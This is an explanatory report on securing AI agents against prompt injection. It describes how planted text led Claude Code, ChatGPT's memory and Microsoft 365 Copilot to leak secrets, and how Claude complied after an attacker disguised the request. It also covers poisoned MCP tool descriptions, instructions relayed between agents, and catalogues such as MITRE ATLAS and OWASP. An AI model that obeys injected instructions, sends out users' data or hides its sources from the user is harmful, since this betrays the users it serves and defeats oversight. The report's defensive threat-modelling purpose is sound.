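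In the demonstration, text planted in a source file entered the context when Claude Code analysed the file. The model took a key from a local file of secrets and passed it to ping, a command exempt from approval, so the developer saw no request. Ping looked up an internet address, and the lookup carried the key to the attacker's server.

Code outside the model enforced a rule here, and it worked as written. The stated rule was to ask before running shell commands, but the enforced rule was to ask unless the command's name was on the list. A list of names doesn't capture whether a command is harmless, because that depends on its arguments and what it does with them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this kind of mismatch as a "semantic gap" between how people express a policy and the level at which code can apply it.

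Claude's refusals slowed the attack but did not stop it. Claude refused direct requests at first and refused to contact domains known for security testing. It complied after Rehberger disguised the purpose of the request and used an ordinary domain.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic reported it fixed on 6 June, in version 1.0.4. *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity 7.1 out of 10. Anthropic has since forced old versions to update.

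The current rule is worded more carefully. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in manual mode the program asks before "most" actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Some commands still run without a prompt because the program treats them as read-only. Anthropic names some of these, such as the commands for listing and searching files, but none of the four from 2025. It also warns that a rule forbidding a shell command matches the command's text, so the rule can miss the same program when the model invokes it in another form. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for restrictions that don't depend on the wording.

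Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish between what an agent can access, which the operating system can limit even when the agent is wrong, and when it must ask for permission. Both kinds of control have gaps. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every program they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files, which the permission rules cover. A team that wants to keep the agent away from a file therefore needs both controls to achieve complete mediation.

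Code that enforces a rule can also contain mistakes. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the network sandbox once treated a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic as permission for all of it. Anthropic released a fix in November 2025. On a machine without centrally managed settings or a company login, a user-installed extension can also approve an action that a permission rule forbids, so a description of that machine's trusted computing base (TCB) has to include the extension.

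### ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. In 2024, outside content could also add to them. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger examined whether such content could reach the memory through connected apps, an uploaded image or web browsing. Embrace The Red's later *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a complete attack. Text on a website entered the context, and the model used the memory tool to store the attacker's instructions. Those instructions then entered every new conversation and made the ChatGPT macOS app request an invisible image from the attacker's server. The request carried the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

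The attack needed an unguarded way into memory and an unguarded way out. OpenAI had introduced a check on image addresses in December 2023, but relied on each app to perform it. According to Rehberger, the web version performed the check but the iOS app didn't, and the macOS and Android apps later launched without it too. This failure fits complete mediation as well as the principles in the paper's table, since one app checked the same request that another didn't.

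In May 2024, OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report about planted memories, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. After a demonstration of the full attack in June, OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September. The fix blocked the attack's path for sending data out, but Rehberger noted at the time that a website or document could still write to memory.

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, from a company that sells security products, describes two later limits that were in place by autumn 2025. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after it had used a connected service such as Gmail, and it could not open an attacker's web addresses that it had read from memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connected service, and that a shared file could still plant instructions in memory. OpenAI fixed the reported flaw on 16 December 2025.

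The stated rule has changed since then. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* now says that saved memories may also include details ChatGPT saves on its own as useful context, and that memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail. Outside text is now a permitted source of memories, at least for some users. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* adds that some app calls and some connected content "can block new Memory writes", but doesn't list them. Users can inspect and delete what ChatGPT remembers. A reviewer who relied on the older help page would expect a stricter rule than the product now follows.

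OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that puts a firmer limit on web access and other outgoing requests. The setting leaves memory unchanged and doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model, so a false memory could still distort an answer, even if an attacker had fewer ways to extract data.

### Do more robust models reduce the need for enforcement?

Enforcement takes engineering time and can make an agent slower or less useful. Lockdown Mode, for example, switches off agent mode and deep research. If training made models reliable enough, these drawbacks might be hard to justify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences inside or around the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and cites Anthropic's January 2026 work on improved classifiers. That work concerns jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model,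 so it is only indirect evidence about defences against instructions planted in an email.

The laboratories' products rely partly on model judgement and partly on enforced rules. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, which shows some confidence in model judgement. But permission rules still apply, including those that require prompting the user. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address some risks of network access. It plans to remove the "Elevated Risk" labels from features once safeguards improve enough. Lockdown Mode disables some features because OpenAI can't give strong deterministic guarantees for them. The role-spoofing experiments by Edelman and colleagues also suggest caution, since no model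 they tested was immune.

The paper gives two reasons why a robust model shouldn't be the only barrier. Natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so a model may misjudge what the user authorised even without an attack. Its behaviour can also change between runs or after small changes to the input. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but an attacker can optimise text against each model separately and then get past both. The paper also cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, in which attacks adapted to particular defences bypassed them.

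They go further and conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past model-based attempts to separate instructions from data. The evidence for "always" is thin, because tests of past models can't establish what future ones will do, but the case for enforcement doesn't depend on the conjecture. With a more robust model, the email assistant would try to write to strangers less often, and the recipient check would still matter when it did. The value of the check depends on how much harm the assistant could do. An assistant that can only draft replies for the employee to send may need little beyond a good model, while one that can send internal documents unattended needs a limit that holds when the model fails.

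The opposite objection is that enforcement will fail as models become more capable, because they will find flaws in whatever confines them. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents described as isolated were in fact connected. The researchers reply that the principles weren't applied throughout the system, so the incident doesn't show that containment can't work. That is a fair reading, but the same reply could be made about almost any breach. It is therefore little evidence that developers can apply the principles completely in a large system, which the researchers themselves call difficult.

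They also claim three practical advantages for explicit policies. People can read the rule behind a decision and check the enforcing code against a specification, instead of only testing it against known attacks. Restrictions are monotonic, meaning that removing a permission never allows something the policy previously excluded, provided the enforcement stays correct and the policy language keeps its meaning. Retraining a model to refuse one request offers no such assurance about its other behaviour.

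### When the enforced rule is the wrong rule

A monitor can enforce a policy perfectly and still permit what its designers wanted to prevent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that its guarantees cover the policy as specified, and that whether the policy captures what users and designers meant remains an open research problem.

The researchers express the ideal as agreement between a natural-language source *N*, such as the user's request or a company rule, and a formal policy *P* that code can enforce. In every state *s* that the system can reach, and for every action *a*:

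*N* permits *a* in *s* if and only if *P* permits *a* in *s*.

An enforced policy *P* and the natural-language rule *N* it implements should permit and forbid the same actions, a condition called mutual entailment. If *P* permits something that *N* forbids, the policy is too loose, and if *P* forbids something that *N* permits, the agent can't do its job. Nobody can check the condition directly, because natural language is ambiguous. For instance, a rule against sharing sensitive documents needs a definition of "sensitive" that code can apply. If the definition is "anything in the confidential folder", it misses a salary list saved elsewhere.

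This is harder for agents than for ordinary software because the right permissions change with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where developers track their work. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its context now contains text from the page that an outsider may have written. Clearing the context would be safe but would lose useful information.

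A language model could translate each request into a policy, as several existing systems do. The translation is only as dependable as the model that makes it, even if deterministic code enforces the result. The researchers name three problems to solve first: defining the policy's terms, finding forms of policy and request that can be compared reliably, and limiting how far the translated policy may depart from the original.

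The email assistant's rule "Write only to known contacts" does not prevent all leaks, even if the sending tool enforces it without exception. The supplier is a known contact, so if text in the supplier's email leads the assistant to attach an internal document to its reply, the recipient check will let the message through.

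## Catalogues of published attacks and how they are used

A team can use public catalogues of published attacks to find threats it might not think to look for, such as a leak through a trusted contact's email. The catalogues differ in what counts as one entry and how much evidence an entry needs, which affects what a team will find.

### What the main catalogues contain

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the US, maintains the most detailed catalogue, MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2026). It contains techniques and case studies. A technique is a method an attacker can use, such as planting text in an agent's memory. MITRE groups the techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims, from reconnaissance to impact. A case study describes a single attack as an ordered chain of techniques.

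ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, released in autumn 2025. By May 2026 there were about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, and the July release brought the number of case studies to 68. Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) reports that MITRE now publishes every month, so a team should record which release it used.

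Version 5.0.0 also added techniques specific to agents, which MITRE developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and sending data out through the arguments of a tool call.

The same version introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has been shown to work in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it worked in a red team exercise (a rehearsed attack by friendly testers) or a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a real attacker used it in an incident.

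The grades help a team decide what to look at first, but they depend on how finely MITRE divides a technique. MITRE grades tool poisoning as Realized, but since July 2026 it has split the technique into three parts, and only hidden behaviour in a tool's code is graded Realized. Malicious instructions in a tool's description are Demonstrated, and malicious results returned at run time are Feasible. A grade can also be lower than the evidence supports. MITRE grades the poisoning of data that an agent reads through a tool as only Feasible, yet in one of its own case studies, SafeBreach researchers steered Google's Gemini with text in a calendar invitation, which seems to be an example of this technique.

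Filtering by platform can also hide relevant entries. MITRE labels each technique by platform, and one of the labels is "Agentic AI". The Drive-by Compromise technique has only the "Enterprise" label, although its description includes an agent reading a malicious web page on a user's behalf.

OWASP maintains two shorter lists. The first is a taxonomy in its *Agentic AI* guide, which originally had 15 threats, such as memory poisoning and tool misuse. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) updated the taxonomy to version 1.1 and released a companion Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The descriptions of Top 10 entries ASI05 to ASI10 below follow Auth0, a company that sells login software.

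| Entry | Risk | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits the agent's identity or permissions |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other outside part is malicious or altered |
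| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a command that lets an attacker take over the system |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted data in memory distorts later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents exchange messages without proper checks on sender or content |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads and grows across connected agents |
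| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | An agent's persuasiveness leads people into unsafe actions |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A compromised agent departs from its intended scope and does harm |

More than 100 people contributed to the Top 10, according to OWASP's press release. They wrote the entries in response to incidents, but the list has no equivalent of MITRE's grades. Some entries name a cause, such as a hijacked goal, and others name a result, such as code execution, so one attack can easily fit several entries.

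Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps* (2026) covers content placed online to manipulate the agents that read it. It groups attacks into six classes by target: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory, and actions; the interaction between many agents; and the human supervisor. Chu's seven-layer grid has no separate layer for the supervisor.

| Catalogue | One entry is | Size | Evidence behind an entry | Version |
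|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique or a case study | About 101 techniques (May 2026), 68 case studies | One of three grades for each technique | July 2026 |
| OWASP taxonomy | A threat | 15 in the first version | Expert judgement | 1.1, December 2025 |
| OWASP Top 10 | A risk | 10 | Expert judgement, informed by incidents | December 2025 |
| *AI Agent Traps* | A class of planted content | 6 | No grades | 2026 |

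### Reducing an attack to five fields

MITRE writes its case studies from the attacker's side. Its case study of EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has 12 steps. In the first three, the researchers prepare the text and a server to receive the data, and the last describes the harm that could follow. A team with a different product needs a shorter form that describes the system under attack. Five fields are usually enough: where the attack enters, what has to be true of the system for the attack to work, which component it affects, what that component then does, and how the data leaves or the harmful action is carried out.

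The table below puts EchoLeak in this form, alongside an attack on users of Postmark, an email delivery service. Someone published a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark. The early versions were legitimate. Once the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the publisher released a version that secretly copied every outgoing email to their own address.

| Field | EchoLeak | Postmark |
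|---|---|---|
| Entry point | An email from outside | An update to the tool's package |
| Preconditions | Incoming mail enters the search index automatically, the assistant can also read confidential files, and the app loads images in answers without a click | The user has installed the impostor's package and accepts the update |
| Component affected | The model, when a later question retrieves the email | The code of the sending tool |
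| Effect | The model looks up confidential data and puts it in the address of an image | The tool adds a hidden recipient to every message |
| Exit | The app's request for the image, relayed through a Microsoft Teams address that its rules allowed | Ordinary outgoing email |

The preconditions are now questions that a team can answer from its own architecture description. The Postmark column also shows a weakness in the email assistant's recipient check. That check is in the sending tool's code, so if the tool came from an outside package, a malicious update could remove the check as well as add the recipient.

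The short form leaves out the controls that failed. EchoLeak bypassed Microsoft's prompt injection classifier, its removal of links from answers and its restrictions on where the app could load content from. Teams that rely on similar controls need to know this, so a list of every control the attack bypassed is worth adding.

Putting several attacks in a common form also shows which steps they share. In February 2026, MITRE mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and diagrammed the sequence of each attack. According to *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), the team used these diagrams to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A control that blocks one of these techniques may stop several attacks.

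### Threat snapshots

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) offers a more formal way to reduce an attack, by recording it as a "threat snapshot". The paper treats a model as keeping nothing between calls, so everything that can influence its next output is in the context. Testers can therefore reproduce the moment of an attack from the context alone, without building the whole agent. A threat snapshot has six fields, three for the agent's state and three for the threat. In the paper's example, an attacker has altered one of the rule files that tell a coding assistant how to write code for a project.

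| Field | What it contains | Poisoned rule file |
|---|---|---|
| Agent description | The agent's function and abilities | An assistant that writes code from plain-language requests |
| Agent state description | The moment of the attack and how the agent got there | The assistant is reviewing code |
| State model context | All the text the model would read without the attack | Tool definitions, messages and files, with a placeholder for the poisoned file |
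| Attack categorisation | The delivery route, the attacker's objective and the kind of model task affected | A file overrides the assistant's instructions, to get a malicious package into the code |
| Attack insertion | A function that adds the attack to the context | Puts the attacker's text into the rule file |
| Attack scoring | A function that rates the output from 0 to 1 | For example, a second model judges whether the assistant added the package or planned to |

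In symbols, *m* is the model, *C* the clean context, and *C*(*a*) the context after the insertion function has added attack *a*. Bazinska and colleagues say that an attacker exploits a vulnerability when the two outputs differ:

*m*(*C*(*a*)) ≠ *m*(*C*)

Taken literally, this is too broad, because adding a harmless sentence or running the model again can also change the output. In practice, the scoring function has to determine whether the attack worked, and testers need to run each attack several times, as the researchers did in their own benchmark. Because the attack text is separate from the rest of the snapshot, testers can also replace it with text adapted to a particular defence.

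The paper recommends that a team modelling its own agent list every delivery route and objective, then write a snapshot for each pair that makes sense. The two routes are indirect injection and direct attacks, in which the attacker addresses the model as its user. The six objectives are to take data out, insert content into the output, manipulate decisions or behaviour, deny service, compromise a system or tool, and get around a content policy. That gives at most 12 pairs before the team separates individual files and tools. The researchers call their categorisation exhaustive, though it covers only attacks in text.

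A snapshot stops at the model's output. The researchers chose this limit to separate weaknesses in models from ordinary software flaws such as wrong permissions, and they acknowledge that the software around the model is crucial to a real agent's security. A longer attack becomes a chain of snapshots, one for each step the attacker needs the model to take. The architecture description still needs to include the steps between those model calls, which happen in stores and other programs.

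The rule file example shows the effect of this limit. ATLAS contains a similar attack, which Pillar Security demonstrated on the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot in March 2025. Poisoned rule files containing instructions in invisible characters could spread through open-source repositories. The snapshot begins with the poisoned file already in place, so it can measure whether a given model follows the file but not whether a developer would have noticed anything before installing it. GitHub responded to Pillar's work at that earlier stage, with a warning about hidden characters on its website.

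### EchoLeak in each scheme

In the Top 10, EchoLeak fits ASI01, since OWASP's announcement illustrates goal hijacking with hidden prompts that make assistants silently leak data. The category identifies the cause of the attack but not how the data gets out. A team could add an injection filter of the kind EchoLeak had already defeated and mark ASI01 as done, while its app still loads images from any address.

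An analyst who used only ATLAS would find how the data got out, because MITRE lists the image request as a separate technique called LLM Response Rendering. The analyst could then look up other attacks that sent data out the same way. But the steps in the chain record only what the attacker did, so they omit the design decision that made EchoLeak serious, which was to let one assistant read both email from strangers and confidential files.

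*AI Agent Traps* would place EchoLeak in several classes, because the hidden instructions target the agent's perception, the indexed email targets its memory and the leak targets its actions. This classification is a useful reminder to examine the search index as a store that outsiders can write to. The app that displayed the answer and requested the image has no obvious class, since it isn't one of the six targets.

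Described as a threat snapshot, EchoLeak would be an indirect attack that aims to extract data. Testers could use it to compare how often different models write confidential data into an image address. The test would not measure whether the app then requests the image, which is the step where an enforced rule could stop the leak.

For these reasons it makes sense to start from ATLAS's chain, reduce it to the five fields, and then check the shorter lists for kinds of attack the chosen cases don't cover.

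### What absence from a catalogue means

An attack appears in a catalogue only if someone studies it, gets it to work and publishes the result, and the catalogue's editors then add it. Some attacks are left out at each of these stages.

MITRE has added 35 case studies since version 5.0.0. It classifies 27 as exercises, mostly by security researchers, and eight as incidents. None of the eight is a successful indirect prompt injection. The Postmark attack worked without deceiving a model. In another incident, someone inserted destructive instructions into Amazon's Q coding extension, but according to Amazon a syntax error kept the code from running. In a third, malware contained text meant to mislead AI malware detectors, but the text failed on the models that Check Point Research tried. Attackers may still have easier methods, or successful injections may go unnoticed or unreported. The catalogue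 doesn't include enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

Four of the 35 cases concern OpenClaw, which also reflects the bias towards products that are easy to inspect. Outsiders can rarely test a company's internal agent, though in one case Zenity got around this by building a customer service agent modelled on one from McKinsey. The contributors also have their own priorities. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their part in MITRE's Secure AI project, including five banks and four security companies but only one healthcare provider, so an agent that schedules hospital beds may get less attention.

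Different catalogues often include attacks published by the same few people. ATLAS includes at least two of the Embrace The Red attacks reviewed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, AI ClickFix and the attack on ChatGPT's memory. Finding an attack in two catalogues therefore isn't independent evidence that it is common.

Vendors' decisions have the most effect on what gets into lists of software vulnerabilities such as the CVE catalogue. Lumia Security showed that an attacker with access to a user's computer could take login tokens from the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft decided that the attack didn't cross a security boundary that would justify a CVE entry. ATLAS includes the attack, but a team that searched only for CVEs could miss it.

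Even well-known attacks can take a long time to appear in a catalogue. Embrace The Red published its work on ChatGPT's memory in 2024, but MITRE listed no technique for memory poisoning until autumn 2025. MITRE added EchoLeak in June 2026, about a year after the attack became public. However, it added an OpenClaw case from 25 January 2026 within two weeks.

Finding no matching attack in a catalogue should reassure a team more when people have closely studied systems like its own. Let *q* be the chance that, if an attack works against a system, a catalogue already lists it. Assuming that catalogues list only attacks that work, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the system is vulnerable by 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.9, as it might be for a heavily studied product, the odds fall by 90%. If *q* is 0.1, which may be closer to the truth for an in-house agent with unusual tools, they fall by only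 10%. Nobody has measured *q* for agents, so both values are only illustrations. A team that finds no matching attack should record the search, including the catalogue and its release, and keep the attack path marked as unresolved in its threat model until it has examined the system's design.

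## Tracing a known attack through an architecture

A catalogue entry describes how an attack moved through someone else's product. To find out whether the attack would work on its own agent, a team has to follow each step through its own architecture and look for anything that would stop it. Christian Schneider has published a guide with a procedure for doing this. The guide ends by offering security assessments that use the method, and Schneider introduces himself as a trainer in a 2026 conference talk, *Every Component Passed Review*, so his criticism of older methods comes from someone who sells an alternative.

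The tracing itself takes three steps:

1. Place every component in one of the five zones, and draw the data flows and trust boundaries between them.
2. For each zone, list every channel through which an attacker could introduce content, including tool responses, retrieved documents and messages from other agents.
3. Write down one concrete attack and follow it across the zones. At each step, ask what could go wrong, what controls would prevent it, and what happens if those controls fail.

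Schneider's full method has five more steps, which turn the most serious paths into attack trees, attach controls to them and challenge those controls.

Asking what happens if a control fails keeps reviewers from ending the trace too early. Suppose a filter scans the email assistant's incoming mail for planted instructions. Reviewers who assume that the filter misses one email will go on to check what the assistant could then read and where it could send that information, instead of marking the attack as blocked. For the same reason, Schneider advises teams to understand the whole path before proposing a fix.

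Schneider has teams write their own scenarios. Starting from a published attack saves some of that work, because the order of the steps and the controls that failed are already documented. The team only has to decide whether any difference in its own architecture would stop the attack at some step.

The talk adds a checklist for the boundaries between zones. Its questions include whether every input carries a trust level into planning and whether unvalidated tool output can write to memory. According to the slide, a team that can't answer "yes" has a gap. That works for the first question, but for the second, "yes" is the bad answer. A team should reword the checklist before using it so that every "yes" means a control is in place.

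### EchoLeak step by step

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the original account from the research team that found the flaw. Copilot could search the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history. Only employees could ask it questions, but anyone could email an employee. The attacker needed no account, only the address of an employee who used Copilot occasionally.

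Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack chain and the protections it bypassed. They worked from public reports and did not reproduce the attack, so their description of Copilot's internals is partly inference. The table below combines the two accounts.

| Step | What passed to what | Protection in place | Why the attack continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | An outsider's email to the mailbox | Ordinary mail filters, and a classifier meant to keep planted instructions away from the model | The email carried no malware and read like a request to its human recipient |
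| Retrieval | The email to the context, next to internal data | Nothing that kept outside mail apart from internal files | Copilot drew on both to answer one question |
| Output | Internal data to the address of an image in the model's answer | A filter that removed outside links from answers | The filter recognised one way of writing a link but not another |
| Display | The answer to the user's app, which requested the image | A list of sites from which the app could load images | The list included a Microsoft Teams service |
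| Exit | The request from the Teams service to the attacker's server | None reported | The service fetched whatever address it received |

The details of how the attack got in matter to anyone who reuses this trace, because accounts of them differ. Schneider's talk describes the planted text as invisible and openly addressed to the AI. In Ravia's account, the email got past the classifier because it never mentioned an AI or an assistant. A team working from the talk's version might conclude that a scan for invisible text would stop the attack.

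The retrieval step worked only if the user asked Copilot a question that brought the email into the context. The label "zero-click" tends to hide this condition, because it means only that the user did not have to open the email or click on anything. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that covered several common office topics, so that many questions would match some part of it. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports instead that Copilot scans mail in the background. Ravia's account is closer to the source, and it gives a team something definite to check, namely which questions cause its agent to retrieve outside mail.

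Ravia describes the model's part in the attack as an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source led the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. The attack could leak anything in the context at that moment, including the chat history, the retrieved files, and the names of the user and the organisation, so how much an attacker could get depended on what Copilot had gathered for that conversation.

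The planted text also led Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it listed, so the user was unlikely to notice the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, the user would have seen at most a broken image.

The researchers tried other exits before the final one, and these earlier attempts are useful for a trace. They began with a link that the user would have to click. They replaced it with an image, which needs no click, but the list of permitted sites blocked the request. They then found a SharePoint service on the list that would relay the request, but only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service needed no accepted invitation. A team that traced only the finished attack might remove the Teams service and stop, leaving the SharePoint route and the clickable link open.

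Reddy and Gujral also mark which of eight defences they expect to stop each step. They label these markings theoretical and state that they ran no experiments, although the text refers once to "our tests". One marking contradicts their own argument. They write that EchoLeak fails by design if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, but they mark a default of using only internal sources as failing to stop the zero-click leak. A team should work out for itself what each defence would do in its own system.

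### Microsoft's fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Goldman, Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found more problems related to the flaw in May, and took about five months overall. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said that was very long for a flaw of this kind and happened partly because the problem was new. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that real attackers had used it.

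Microsoft told Goldman only that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now reportedly strips the overlooked kind of link and embedded images from incoming outside content, and customers can reportedly stop it from using outside messages in certain contexts. Both changes act early in the path. It is unclear from either account whether Microsoft also changed the Teams service.

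Microsoft (2025) explained its general approach in July without naming EchoLeak. It assumes that some planted instructions will get through, so it tries to block the known ways for data to leave, using rules that don't depend on the model. It had already blocked an earlier leak through images, reported by Johann Rehberger, in this way, and says that it looks for variants of each reported flaw. The policy is sound, but these rules protect only against the cases they cover. EchoLeak got past the link filter, which was ordinary code, because its links were written in a way the filter didn't recognise.

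This history also makes EchoLeak less surprising than the word "first" in the titles suggests. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post named after Ravia's article, Willison calls it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. A team that had traced one of those earlier leaks through Copilot would have found the same exit for data, though not necessarily the Teams service.

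A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another attack on the same product, a three-stage chain that could expose emails and private files after a single click. The planted text arrived through a link instead of an email. According to TechRadar, the other two flaws were a timing error in how the page displayed answers and a Bing service that relayed requests past the list of permitted sites. Microsoft says in *CVE-2026-42824* that it has fully mitigated the flaw.

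How a team words each step of a trace therefore affects what it checks. A team that records EchoLeak's exit as "any permitted site that fetches other addresses on request", rather than "the Teams service", will check Bing as well as Teams.

### Two reviews of the same architecture

Four parts of an assistant each pass the hypothetical component review in Schneider's guide. The right-hand column of the table below shows EchoLeak's path through the same four parts and through the display of answers, which the review leaves out.

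| Part | Component review | Path review |
|---|---|---|
| Email intake | Pass: access to the mailbox requires a login, and standard checks partly verify senders | Strangers can still put text into the mailbox |
| Retrieval | Pass: the system parses and filters its inputs | The stranger's text enters the context along with confidential data |
| Model | Pass: only authorised people can reach the model and its system prompt | The stranger's text can influence what the model writes about that data |
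| Tool connectors | Pass: only approved tools run, with permission checks | The attack doesn't need them |
| Display of answers | Not reviewed | The app sends a request to an address that the model wrote |
| Result | Every part passes | The design fails, because confidential data can reach an outside server |

The four passes may all be correct. They establish who can log in to the mailbox, who can call the model and which tools can run. But a login check on the mailbox doesn't show who wrote the text inside it, and the design fails the path review on that point.

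EchoLeak relied on weaknesses in the link filter and the Teams service, so Schneider goes too far in concluding that nothing was broken and every step worked as designed. The filter missed a kind of link it was meant to remove. The Teams service would fetch an address the attacker chose, which Reddy and Gujral classify as server-side request forgery, a familiar flaw in web applications. Ravia also describes the chain as a mixture of traditional and AI flaws. A component review that included the display and the Teams service could have found both weaknesses, so part of the failure in Schneider's example comes from an incomplete list of components.

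But finding the flaws might not have been enough, because a reviewer who sees the relay only as a service that fetches outside addresses may reasonably give it a low priority. TechRadar makes the same point about SearchLeak, whose three flaws could do little harm separately. Tracing the path shows that the relay is serious because it connects to confidential files.

The comparison also favours the path review because Schneider's path reviewer already knows about EchoLeak and the component reviewer doesn't. A fair test would give both reviewers the architecture as it stood in 2024 and the attacks published by then. Nobody has reported such a test.

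Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, examines a more extreme case, in which a later message activates a dormant instruction that has spread to many agents. No single part is catastrophic, but together they could destroy data on a large scale. Matsuoka adds that in any trace, a path whose steps were shown in separate experiments remains a hypothesis until someone observes the complete attack, and that success rates from one experiment don't carry over to another. EchoLeak meets that standard because its discoverers ran the entire chain against the real product. Schneider's other scenarios are constructed examples, and a team should label them that way in its threat model.

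### A poisoned tool description

In one of these scenarios, a developer's assistant uses MCP to reach code repositories, the systems that build and release software, and cloud infrastructure. The developer installs an MCP server that manages packages, the outside code a project depends on.

The attack enters through the server's tool description. The agent reads this description to decide when to use the tool, so text written by the server's author enters the context before the developer has asked for anything. The description contains a hidden instruction to handle the developer's credentials as part of a supposed check. When the developer later asks about the project's packages, the agent includes the check in its plan and sends the credentials out with the request. The developer receives a correct answer and sees nothing unusual.

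Schneider's two versions of the scenario differ in how the credentials leave, which affects what would stop the attack. In the guide, the agent sends the credentials to the attacker's domain. A rule that limits the agent to known domains would stop that. In the talk, the agent reads local files that contain secrets and passes their contents to the tool as an argument. The developer has already approved the tool, so the call looks routine. If the server runs on the attacker's computer, the attacker receives the credentials as soon as the agent makes the call.

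Schneider recommends running each MCP server with minimal privileges, so that a package tool can't open the developer's keys. This isolation works if the server tries to read the keys itself. In the talk's version of the attack, however, the agent reads them with whatever file access it has, so the server doesn't need access. The trace therefore has to cover the agent's permissions as well as the server's. Pinning the tool description doesn't help if it already contained the hidden instruction when the developer approved it.

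Asking what happens if a control fails reveals other paths to check. If the domain rule covers web requests but not DNS lookups, data could leave through those lookups, as it did in the Claude Code attack. If one tool can read credentials and another can reach the internet, isolating them achieves little when the agent carries text between them. Schneider suggests separate processes with no shared memory or credentials, but process isolation doesn't divide the agent's context, which the tools also share.

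### Agents that trust one another

Schneider's multi-agent scenario is a customer service system with four agents. A triage agent reads customers' messages and routes them. A knowledge agent looks up information, a transaction agent changes accounts, and a supervisor agent coordinates the others and keeps records.

A customer submits a request that contains hidden instructions. The triage agent includes them in its message to the knowledge agent, which adds real information and passes everything on to the transaction agent. The transaction agent treats the message as coming from a trusted agent and makes an unauthorised change to an account. The supervisor records the change as legitimate because each agent followed the agreed procedure for exchanging messages.

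Each agent's log looks normal on its own. The triage agent routed a request, the knowledge agent looked something up, and the transaction agent carried out an instruction from a source it was set up to obey. To detect the attack, a monitor has to compare the final action with what the customer was entitled to ask for.

Having the agents sign their messages would not stop this attack. Signatures would let the transaction agent confirm who sent each message, so an outsider could not impersonate the triage agent. But in this attack the message does come from another agent in the system, and the signature identifies only that agent, not the person whose words the message contains.

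Schneider proposes that the triage agent, which anyone can write to, should have no way to instruct the transaction agent, which can change accounts. If that separation fails, a person should approve sensitive changes after seeing the chain of messages that led to them. To guard against people approving everything, the system should increase scrutiny once the approval rate passes 95%. Schneider gives no evidence for that figure, and a high approval rate is a weak sign of inattention because nearly all the requests may be legitimate.

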